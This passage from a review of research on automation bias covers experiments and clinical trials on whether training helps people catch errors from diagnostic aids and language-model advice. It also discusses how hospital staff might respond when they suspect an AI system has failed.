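A larger experiment tested whether a single wrong diagnosis makes people more careful with the next. It appears in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010) and, at greater length, in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), so they count as one result.

The 88 participants were again engineering students. They learned to find faults by hand, passed a test, and practised briefly with a version of AFIRA that made no mistakes. The researchers told them that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check. For half of them, AFIRA then misdiagnosed the first fault of the main session. After that it gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, and then a wrong one.

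| Correct diagnoses just before the final, wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

This is the best AutoCAMS evidence that experiencing an automation failure reduces commission errors as well as increasing checks. The result is statistically fragile because only 11 people made the error. One more error among the students with earlier experience would have made the result not significant at the conventional 5% level on the researchers' test.

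Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who met the second failure soon after the first. Among those who saw 20 correct diagnoses in between, the two groups differed by one person. This pattern could be due to chance, and Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. But the groups are too small to rule out that the protection fades as the aid keeps working. This matters in practice because a radiologist may see hundreds of correct outputs between failures.

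The records of checking suggest a longer-lasting effect. Over the two-hour session, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap did not shrink significantly. They also did not take significantly longer to check. Their trust in AFIRA fell sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, while their checking stayed almost complete. If clinicians behaved the same way, a hospital could keep them checking a system without having to keep them suspicious of it.

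### Checking without noticing

More checking does not always help. In another experiment in the same article, 42 students worked with one of three versions of AFIRA, which differed in how much of the repair they automated. All three versions gave 18 correct diagnoses in the main session and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the versions. In a comparison group without the aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly.

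Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to recognise the error. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, apparently because something did not fit. Those who followed the diagnosis spent no more time than they had when AFIRA was right.

In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked the student what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as AFIRA's diagnosis implied, although the gauge had shown a much lower figure. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA but followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason.

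Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour of those four "looking-but-not-seeing". The four may instead have taken in the reading and misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. Most of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis recalled the readings well, but they had just used those readings to catch a mistake, which would have made the readings easier to remember.

Either way, a click is poor evidence that someone has checked. If a hospital judged its training by how often nurses open the laboratory results after an alert, it would count these students as careful. It would learn more by staging an error and recording whether nurses catch it.

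### When the aid is wrong and when it is gone

A hospital can easily rehearse an outage by switching a system off for an afternoon, but wrong output is harder to stage safely, and people seem to need more help with it. In another process-control simulation, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let participants get used to an aid that worked perfectly. Then, without warning, it either gave wrong advice or gave none.

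Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more than missing advice did. Participants who lost the aid took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but largely managed. Wickens and colleagues conclude that designers should make an aid show when it is less confident. The experiment did not test training, but its result suggests that an outage drill prepares staff for losing the aid, which is the easier of the two problems.

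A missing alert can still be serious. Someone who gets no advice on diagnosing a fault still knows the fault exists. But when AFIRA missed an alarm, nothing alerted the students to the problem, and most of those given only a warning overlooked it. On a ward, an offline chatbot is probably like the missing advice, and a sepsis alert that fails to fire is like the missed alarm.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

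In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. They wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

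Manzey is also an author of all the AutoCAMS experiments described here, so this is not a dispute between rival groups. Manzey and colleagues evidently saw no contradiction, since they cite the review in the same 2012 article where they suggest that training should take account of the value of encountering failures.

The review and the experiments agree that instructions alone are not enough to make people catch automation failures reliably. Researchers in Berlin told every student that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Most of those who received only a warning still failed to notice the first time the aid missed an alarm, and 18 of 42 in another experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis.

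The review's sentence about training is well supported if "prevented" means eliminated, but too strong if it means reduced at all. Practice with missed alarms cut omission errors at the first failure from 80% to 18%, which still leaves almost one trained person in five making the error. If those rates applied to 40 nurses who each faced one silent failure, 32 would overlook it after a warning and about seven after practice. Hospitals have good reason to provide this practice, but they should not rely on it as their only safeguard.

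The kind of training matters too. Most practice with a reliable product consists of watching it succeed, as with the cases chosen for Sepsis Watch at Duke. Manzey and colleagues suggest that each correct output raises trust, so people check less, and because this usually has no bad consequences, they then check even less. One failure affects trust much more than one success. So ordinary practice could leave automation bias unchanged, or make it slightly worse, while practice with failures reduces it. That would reconcile the review's remark about simple practice with everything the Berlin group found.

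Its finding about experts deserves more attention from hospitals. Experienced staff may have learned mainly that the system is usually right, so a hospital that trains only new nurses cannot assume that the rest have already learned to catch failures.

### How long the effect lasts

In all these AutoCAMS experiments, the students encountered the first failure and took the final test on the same day. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) distinguish two goals of training, learning a skill quickly and retaining it through periods without practice, and note that different workplaces may need to emphasise one or the other. Hospitals need to emphasise retention, because months may pass between noticeable failures.

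There is a little evidence from tests held longer after training. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task. The automation worked perfectly for one group, sometimes missed faults for another, and sometimes misdiagnosed them for a third. A week later, they took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis, so the limits of practising only one kind of failure were still visible after a week. Wrong diagnoses again caused many more errors than missed faults. The groups' trust in the automation differed at the start of the test, but those differences disappeared as it went on.

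A week is still short compared with the time a hospital keeps an AI system. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance normally develops over months and years, but their experiments had to compress it into hours. None of this evidence shows how often staff would need refresher training.

Staff would also have to adjust when a system changes, and people may be slow to do that. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants worked with automation whose reliability changed, and learned immediately how well they had done. Their trust fell in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, participants had only one task, classifying vessels. The authors suspect that busier operators may stop tracking how well the automation performs and rely on their earlier opinion of it.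 If that is right, a nurse who practised with last year's version of a sepsis alert might treat the new version like the old one.

The biggest difference between AutoCAMS and a ward may be how clear the evidence is. In AutoCAMS, the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, so a student who checked them properly could be certain that AFIRA was wrong. A nurse who doubts a sepsis score often can't be so sure. Failure practice might therefore make nurses check more often without making them right more often. It might also lead them to overrule more correct outputs. The AutoCAMS reports do not cover whether students who had met failures rejected more of AFIRA's correct diagnoses than the others did.

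## What trials of training for clinicians have found

The Berlin experiments compared students who had experienced failures in practice with students who had only been warned about them. Hospitals need the same comparison for nurses and doctors, using the kind of AI they work with. Several trials have tested clinicians after training in AI, but most trained every participant, so they can't show what the training changed.

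### Trained physicians and planted errors

In the best-known trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

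The physicians could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial record in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and "should be identifiable by trained doctors".

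The main outcome was a reasoning score. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for listing three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one, and proposing up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
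|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups saw the same advice. If the planted errors did not lower scores in those three, they lowered scores in the altered cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the others were unaffected, wrong advice lowered the scores of those who read it by roughly 40 points in each altered case.

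Under the same assumption about the unaltered cases, the physicians still chose the right top diagnosis in about 62% of the altered ones, so they did not always follow the errors.

### What the trial can and cannot show

The trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of AI literacy training. It does not show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. If untrained physicians had lost 30 points to the same errors, the training would have roughly halved the loss. If they had lost 14 points, it would have made no difference, and if they had lost only 5, it would have made the loss worse.

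The trial also had no group that worked without AI. If the physicians who saw errors would have scored 73% unaided, the flawed set of recommendations did no net harm, and the whole gap between the groups is the benefit they would have gained from error-free recommendations.

The entry rules required training with hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content, but the trial record does not mention staged failures. The result therefore counts against relying on a literacy course but provides little evidence about failure-exposure training, which reduced errors in the spacecraft simulation.

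Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in reply to the trial that its result reflects the general effect of wrong information on reasoning. If they are right, the same wrong suggestion in a colleague's referral letter might have misled the physicians just as much. The trial can't settle this, because participants received the planted errors only from ChatGPT. The experiment that Sánchez cites supports the reply, because wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

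The objection bears more on what training should teach than on whether the problem is real. If physicians are just as easily misled by people, a course on how language models work addresses only part of the problem, and teaching them to test any suggestion against the patient's findings might do more. But a hospital that offers a chatbot for every case still exposes its doctors to a new source of mistaken suggestions, whatever the psychological mechanism is called.

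### The same course, with and without a language model

The same group had already tested whether trained physicians benefit from a language model at all. In that trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned 60 physicians to use either GPT-4o plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, the average reasoning score was 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

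That is a large benefit from access to the model. The paper says this underscores the "critical need for AI education", which doesn't follow, because both groups had been trained. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, required all participants to have at least 10 hours of training. Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), where the lead researchers work, says the participants completed 20 hours, which covered how to recognise AI errors.

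In an American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians with and without GPT-4 but did not give them a comparable course. According to Sánchez, they scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A language model therefore helped physicians who had taken a course a great deal and apparently did very little for those who had not. This contrast may suggest that the course made the difference, but it does not establish that.

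But the American physicians started from 74% and the Pakistani physicians from 43%. Even a perfect score would have raised the Americans by only 26 points, less than the Pakistani physicians gained. The trials also used different versions of the model and drew physicians from different health systems. Training could explain some of the contrast, but so could any of these differences.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Some physicians may have written poor prompts, and some probably read a good answer and disregarded it. Disregarding the model was not always a mistake, since LUMS reports that physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases. Qazi attributes this to red flags and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed.

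Physicians with 20 hours of training followed bad advice in one trial and apparently failed to use good advice in the other. This suggests that a general course does not reliably prevent either mistake. A course that only made physicians more suspicious might help them catch the planted errors but widen the gap between them and the model.

Scores from the two trials are not directly comparable. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, higher than the 71.4% scored by those who used unaltered GPT-4o in the earlier trial. The planted errors are unlikely to explain the higher score. The cases or the marking may have differed, and physicians in the planted-error trial received finished recommendations instead of prompting the model themselves.

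### Asking physicians to judge the system first

Trust calibration means matching one's trust in a system to its reliability. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested a simple way of encouraging it at a Japanese university hospital. Patients answer questions on a tablet in the waiting room, and the system, AI Monshin, writes up their medical history and lists ten possible diagnoses.

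Twenty physicians each read 20 patient histories with AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. The researchers also asked half of the physicians whether they believed the correct diagnosis was on each list. The lists included the correct diagnosis in ten of the 20 cases. The missing diagnoses included some common ones, such as shingles and heart failure, each with a typical presentation.

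The extra question did not help. Physicians who answered it were right in 41.5% of cases, and the others in 46%. The confidence interval runs from about 4 percentage points better with the question to 13 points worse. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but with ten physicians in each group, a small one remains possible. Sakamoto and colleagues call the study a quasi-experiment, but a computer assigned the physicians to the groups at random.

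The answers to the extra question are more revealing than the comparison, because they give both a catch rate and a rate of unjustified doubt:

| | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it was on the list | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was missing | 13 | 36 |

The physicians recognised a bad list in 36 of 100 judgements of bad lists, and wrongly doubted a good list in 13 of 100 judgements of good ones. Their overall accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 50% for always answering "yes".

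They also diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the list correctly, and 20.8% when they had not. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this association held after adjusting for how common and how typical the disease was. It is weak evidence that calibrating trust improves diagnosis, because knowing the diagnosis would also produce good calibration. A physician who has worked out that the patient has shingles can check whether shingles is on the list.

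The exercise may even have made physicians trust the system more, although its accuracy on these cases was only 50%. Afterwards, seven of the ten physicians who had answered the extra question put its accuracy at 60% or more, compared with two of the ten who had not. The difference in average confidence between the groups could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the Japanese physicians judged the list 20 times without ever being told whether they were right. The AutoCAMS students, by comparison, found out about every fault they had overlooked. Sakamoto and colleagues also contrast their method with an earlier drone simulation, in which the system warned people when they trusted it too much and their performance improved.

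### Lectures and workshops for students and residents

Medical schools have begun to combine a lecture on AI with a case in which students use it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried this with 185 second-year students who had not yet started work on the wards. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again.

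Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who had done worst at the start gained most, though some of them might have improved just by thinking again. Both the students whose answers got better and those whose answers got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose answers did not change. Students could therefore tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made their answers better or worse.

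Among students whose accuracy changed, more than a quarter became less accurate shortly after a lecture on the limits of AI. Every student heard the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether the lecture reduced the number who were misled.

*Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which final-year students at Imperial College London, without any such lecture, judged GPT-3.5's answers to ten exam questions. Five of the answers were wrong. A median of 56% of students judged an answer correctly and could give an accurate reason.

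The results for each question are more informative. Averaged across the questions, and counting correct judgements regardless of the reason given, students recognised about 71% of the wrong answers but also rejected about 43% of the correct ones. At these rates, students judging 1,000 outputs of which 50 were wrong, as in the earlier worked example, would catch about 36 errors and reject more than 400 correct answers. These rates may not apply to ordinary clinical AI output, because the students were judging answers to exam questions and fewer of them responded as the session went on.

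Students most often credited pathology teaching and interactive cases with helping them judge the answers. This fits the idea that people catch errors mainly by knowing the medicine, although the finding reflects only what students believed had helped. Only 5% knew the concept of "clinical prompt engineering".

*Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites Waldock and colleagues as finding that students identified only 56% of AI errors even with specific training. But the students had received no AI training, so the figure is not evidence for or against such training.

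Shorter courses tend to measure how participants feel. Stephenson, Daum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a 30-minute workshop for hospital residents at the Mayo Clinic. The residents spent ten minutes putting a fictional patient's problem to a language model of their choice and comparing the replies. They saw that different tools gave different answers, and only then learned a method for checking them, which has three steps:

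- Rephrase the prompt, ask the model to justify its answer, and see whether the answer holds.
- Check the claims against guidelines or published research.
- Decide whether the advice suits this particular patient.

The share of residents confident that they could appraise AI output rose from 60.4% before the workshop to 79.5% after it, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The surveys were anonymous, with 53 replies before and 44 after, so nobody knows how many individuals changed their minds. Stephenson and colleagues do not claim that the workshop caused the change.

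The workshop did not test whether the residents caught more errors, though a test that included a few wrong recommendations, given before and after the workshop, would have added perhaps 20 minutes. If the residents caught no more errors than before, their increased confidence would be a concern, since people who feel able to spot mistakes may check less. Having residents try the tools before teaching them the method seems sensible.

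*Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* has the same limitation, with a larger sample. After a course, 139 fifth-year students rated their own AI literacy at 4.23, up from 3.57. A national survey, *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, gives some reason to hope that such ratings are related to behaviour, because students who reported a better understanding of AI were more likely to say that they double-checked its output. But careful students may be more likely both to read about AI and to check their work, and the survey relied on students' own reports of checking.

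### Practice with errors that the teacher knows about

In the Mayo Clinic workshop, neither the residents nor the teacher knew in advance what the language models would get wrong. Teachers can avoid this by using a fixed set of outputs. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* describes an exercise in which new medical students critique ten known sets of ChatGPT output, compare their criticisms in small groups, and receive individual feedback on the references they cite. If the students had written their own prompts, the teachers would have faced more than 150 different outputs and could not have prepared for the errors.

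New students know very little medicine, however. The exercise deliberately comes before any teaching on genetic diseases, so it trains them to look things up. An experienced nurse instead needs to notice that something is wrong without being told to look for it.

Errors can also arise naturally in a simulation. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, trainees practised handing over patients from the operating theatre to intensive care while an AI assistant listened and drafted the handover note. Five notes contained 18 errors. Seven were wrong statements, such as recording ephedrine when the speaker had said phenylephrine (both drugs raise blood pressure). Five were omissions, three were additions, and three put correct information under the wrong heading.

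In the debriefing, the trainees compared the notes with what they had said, and used them to discuss their own omissions and the limits of AI. This is close to failure-exposure training for AI scribes, because trainees see real errors in a note of a conversation they have just had. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the assistant could help teach handovers, so they did not test whether the trainees later caught more errors in other notes.

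Several recent papers recommend going further and deliberately including AI errors in training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations. It also proposes that clinicians first assess the patient without the AI, and pause when its advice conflicts with the patient's condition. Ong and colleagues recommend regular simulator sessions like the ones airline pilots attend. They cite drills in which eye surgeons rehearse a serious complication of surgery, but note that hospitals often run these ad hoc.

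*The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* warns that simulation teachers are not yet trained to run such sessions. They know how to debrief a team of people after an emergency, but not how to write a scenario in which the AI misleads the team, or how to identify when someone trusted it too much. None of these proposals is accompanied by a trial.

### Teaching where a particular model fails

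If staff learned where a particular system is weak, they could doubt it only in those cases. Researchers call introducing users to a specific model "onboarding". In the 2019 paper *"Hello AI"*, Cai and colleagues investigated what medical practitioners need from onboarding. A study of needs can guide what a course should contain, but cannot show that the course will reduce errors.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing the lessons automatically. An algorithm places past cases in a mathematical space where similar cases lie close together, then searches for neighbourhoods in which people wrongly relied on the AI or wrongly ignored it. A language model describes each neighbourhood, comparing it with cases outside and revising the description until it fits. People study the resulting rules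 before they start work with the AI.

The tests used two non-clinical tasks, object detection in images and question answering. Onboarding improved results on only one of them, so even a lesson tailored to the model and its users' habits does not reliably help.

The approach is still attractive for hospitals. Suppose a system that reads chest X-rays is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and 30 of those errors are among 100 scans of patients with chest injuries. Radiologists who recheck those 100 scans will re-examine 30 of the 50 errors, compared with five on average if they choose 100 scans at random. The system in the Vietnamese hospital, which often missed broken ribs and collarbones, had roughly this kind of weakness.

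The method needs cases with known correct answers and a record of when staff followed the system, which many hospitals do not have. It also needs errors that cluster in groups people can recognise. A radiologist can tell that a patient has fallen off a ladder, but not which scans are unlike most of those the model learned from. If a chatbot occasionally made up a drug dose with no describable pattern, there would be very little to teach staff. A software update can also change which cases the system tends to get wrong.

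### Rehearsing with nurses before an alert goes live

Hospitals sometimes use simulation to prepare for a new alert. Kang, Rossetti and colleagues did this in 2020 for CONCERN, a system that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from patterns in nurses' record-keeping (*Designing and testing clinical simulations of an early warning system*). CONCERN shows the risk as a green, yellow or red circle beside the patient's name.

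Seventeen nurses took part, five individually and twelve as a group. Each session lasted 45 minutes, with about 5 for the introduction, 30 for the scenario and 10 for discussion. The nurses used a copy of the patient-record screen on a laptop or tablet, so the sessions could take place on the ward.

The scenario began with a stable patient and a green circle. Eighteen hours later, the circle had turned yellow and the patient said something was wrong, although the vital signs were still normal. Nurses then planned more frequent checks and, in most sessions, contacted a doctor.

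Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the alert worked as intended. But the patient complained at the same time as the circle changed colour, and a good nurse would respond to the complaint even without the alert. Nurses in two sessions said they thought the patient was declining because the patient had said so, which suggests that some were responding to the complaint.

The sessions changed the software and the preparation for its launch. The nurses wanted to know when a patient's risk level had changed, so the developers added an indicator for it. The nurses also warned that repeated false alarms would make staff stop trusting the system, which led the team to reconsider how many patients it should mark yellow. The hospital recruited volunteer nurses to teach their colleagues and pass complaints to the developers. It also provided posters, pocket cards and an explanation of how the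 algorithm worked.

However, the alert in the scenario was correct, so nurses did not practise responding to an AI failure. A small change would have made it a test of omission errors. The patient could say that something was wrong while the circle stayed green, and the researchers could record how many nurses still called the doctor. That version would suit CONCERN particularly well, because the system draws on what nurses record. If a busy ward falls behind with its records, the system may understate a patient's risk.

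No doctors took part because Kang and colleagues found it hard to recruit clinicians early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The nurses practised calling about a yellow circle, but nobody practised receiving the call. Receiving the call was the step that caused confusion with Sepsis Watch at Duke.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Who took part | Training and length | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Latest test |
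|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, planted errors | 44 physicians | AI literacy, 20 hours | Equally trained physicians with unaltered advice | Diagnostic reasoning | One session after the course |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 60 physicians | AI literacy, 20 hours | Equally trained physicians without a language model | Diagnostic reasoning, time | One session after the course |
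| Sakamoto and colleagues | 20 physicians | One extra question per case, no feedback | Physicians without the question | Diagnostic accuracy, judgement of the AI's list | During the exercise |
| Hayden and colleagues | 185 medical students | Lecture and one case | The same students before they used AI | Diagnostic accuracy | During the exercise |
| Waldock and colleagues | 148 medical students | No AI training | None | Judgement of ten AI answers | During a revision lecture |
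| Stephenson and colleagues | 72 eligible residents | Critical appraisal, 30 minutes | Survey before the workshop | Confidence, concern, trust | Immediately afterwards |
| *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* | 139 medical students | Course on AI in clinical reasoning | The same students before the course | Self-rated AI literacy | After the course |
| Mozannar and colleagues | People doing non-clinical tasks | Rules about when to rely on the AI | People without the rules | Accuracy with the AI | After onboarding |
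| Kang and colleagues | 17 nurses | Simulated alert, 45 minutes | None | Responses to the scenario, opinions | End of the session |

Only Sakamoto and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to do the exercise or go without it, and the exercise was very limited training because it only repeated a question, without feedback. None of the studies in the table gave one group of clinicians proper training, left another untrained, and compared how well they caught planted errors. A newer trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, included 72 physicians, but again all of them had already had AI training.

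Everyone in the table read the AI output directly. The table includes no pharmacists, phlebotomists or laboratory scientists, and the only nurses are the 17 who tried out CONCERN. A course for laboratory scientists would need different exercises, such as recognising a pattern in the requests or a fault in the data link.

As the last column shows, none of the trials tested participants months after the training. Waldock and colleagues mention a five-week introductory course on medical AI for students, whose organisers reported difficulty with knowledge retention. This gives some reason to expect the effects of a half-hour workshop to fade. Staff turnover adds to the problem for hospitals, because agency nurses and others who arrive after a workshop will have missed it.

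The trh settings were also much calmer than a hospital. The Pakistani physicians had twelve and a half minutes for each case, with no interruptions and no other patients waiting. Physicians who can find a planted error under those conditions may miss it at the end of a night shift. However, a real patient can also expose an error by getting worse.

None of the trials measured patient outcomes. Planting wrong advice in real care would be dangerous, so a trial that did would have to wait for the AI system to make its own errors, most of which harm nobody. Such a trial would need many hospitals, with some introducing the training earlier than others.

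A trial of whether training improves error detection would be much easier. Suppose training raises the catch rate from 30% to 60% and the wrongful override rate from 1% to 4%, as in the earlier worked example. To have an 80% chance of detecting each change at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 40 decisions on wrong outputs and 420 on correct ones in each group. Thirty trained and 30 untrained clinicians would be enough if each judged two wrong outputs and 14 correct ones.

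Decisions made by the same person tend to be similar, so a real trial would need more people, perhaps 50 in each group, which would make it about twice the size of the Pakistani trials. The researchers could test the same clinicians again on new cases six months later, then offer the course to the untrained group.

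## What staff should do when they suspect a failure

The trials of training measure only whether clinicians spot a wrong output. Spotting one doesn't protect patients unless someone acts, and a nurse who correctly judges an alert to be wrong may have no authority to ignore it and no other treatment to offer. A case from an American emergency department shows why staff need separate preparation for responding to a suspected failure.

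### The nurse who refused to give fluids

A few years ago, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the sepsis protocol required. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Failing kidneys can't clear a large volume of fluid, which can end up in the lungs. Hart objected, the charge nurse insisted because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without a large volume of fluid.

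This version comes from Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Hart had already told the story to the Associated Press, whose March 2025 report appears in Indianapolis Business Journal as *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. That report describes a slow infusion of fluids and does not mention dopamine. The two versions may be compatible, since dopamine is also given by slow drip. Both rely mainly on Hart's account. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

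Neither article says whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct. The danger came from the alert's link to a standard treatment, which the charge nurse applied without an exception for kidney failure. Hart only needed to ask whether the next action was safe for this patient, which is usually much easier to judge at the bedside than whether the software has made an error.

### From suspicion to action

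The response breaks down into six steps, and each depends on something that the hospital has to arrange beforehand.

| Step | What has to be in place | What happened in Henderson |
|---|---|---|
| Check against an independent source | Time with the patient, and evidence that does not come from the same data as the output | Hart examined the patient and saw the catheter |
| Protect the patient | Permission to hold a risky action, and someone who can order a different one | Hart withheld the fluids, and a doctor ordered another treatment |
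| Overrule the output or stop the system | A clear right to overrule, and someone on duty who can switch the system off | The charge nurse insisted, and the doctor overheard by chance |
| Switch to the fallback | A way of working without the AI that staff still practise | The doctor chose a treatment by ordinary clinical judgement |
| Tell colleagues who rely on the same output | A list of who receives it and a quick way to reach them | Neither article mentions it |
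| Report | A short form and a named person who replies | Neither article mentions it |

If an action is hard to undo, such as giving a large dose of fluid, staff should instead pause it before they check. But pausing is also risky, because the patient may really have sepsis. Hart's refusal alone would have left a woman with dangerously low blood pressure untreated. A hospital could, for example, let any nurse hold alert-triggered fluids for a dialysis patient, provided a doctor reviews the patient within ten minutes.

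Checking alerts takes time that staff may not have. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, estimates that about half the alerts from the hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Some alerts also give staff little to check. At UC Davis Health, a chest sensor called BioButton flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics, according to Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers when nurses asked how quickly they had to respond. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot and said its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

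A general statement that AI only supports judgement gives a nurse little protection in an argument with a supervisor. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, is campaigning to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, says that doctors who overrule an AI system and turn out to be wrong have to defend the decision, so agreeing can seem less risky.

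Stopping a whole system requires more authority than overruling one output, because it affects every patient. A sepsis alert that misses 40% of cases still catches 60%, so switching it off helps patients only if staff find more cases without it than with it. Ong and colleagues describe the rule that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step or disengage it until they do. A hospital could likewise reduce a system's role without switching it off, for example by stopping an alert from triggering a treatment protocol but leaving the score on the screen.

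Staff can easily forget to tell colleagues about a failure once their own patient is safe. When the nurse in Pennsylvania discovered the pager failure, every other unit was still relying on its pagers. If staff suspect a sepsis alert is wrong, they might need to tell a pharmacist who is already preparing antibiotics. If the fault is in a scribe's note, someone also has to correct the note.

Bakhtiari proposes a similar sequence for radiotherapy teams. When a team finds a gap in the AI's organ outlines, it pauses the treatment, works out what the missing part means for the patient and decides what to do next. A named "physicist of the day" leads the response, the team discusses the incident at the next morning's meeting, and it then goes into the department's reporting system. Naming one person each day would suit other departments, but Bakhtiari's letter includes no test of the scheme.

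Guidance for nurses is at an even earlier stage. In *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) offer a seven-part memory aid for judging AI recommendations at the bedside, and urge managers to set up escalation pathways. They asked 31 nursing and healthcare professionals to rate whether each part was relevant. The average score was 0.78, below the preset threshold of 0.90. They have not yet tested the aid in use.

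### Intensive-care physicians given unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these steps in a simulated ward in London. The ward had a mannequin for a patient, a monitor, a paper chart, and a researcher who played the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system, and chose again. The researchers had written all the recommendations. For each physician, four were safe and two were dangerous over- or underdoses.

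The physicians also said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%). In about seven more cases they asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead, which brings the total to 92%. About six unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead without an objection or a second opinion.

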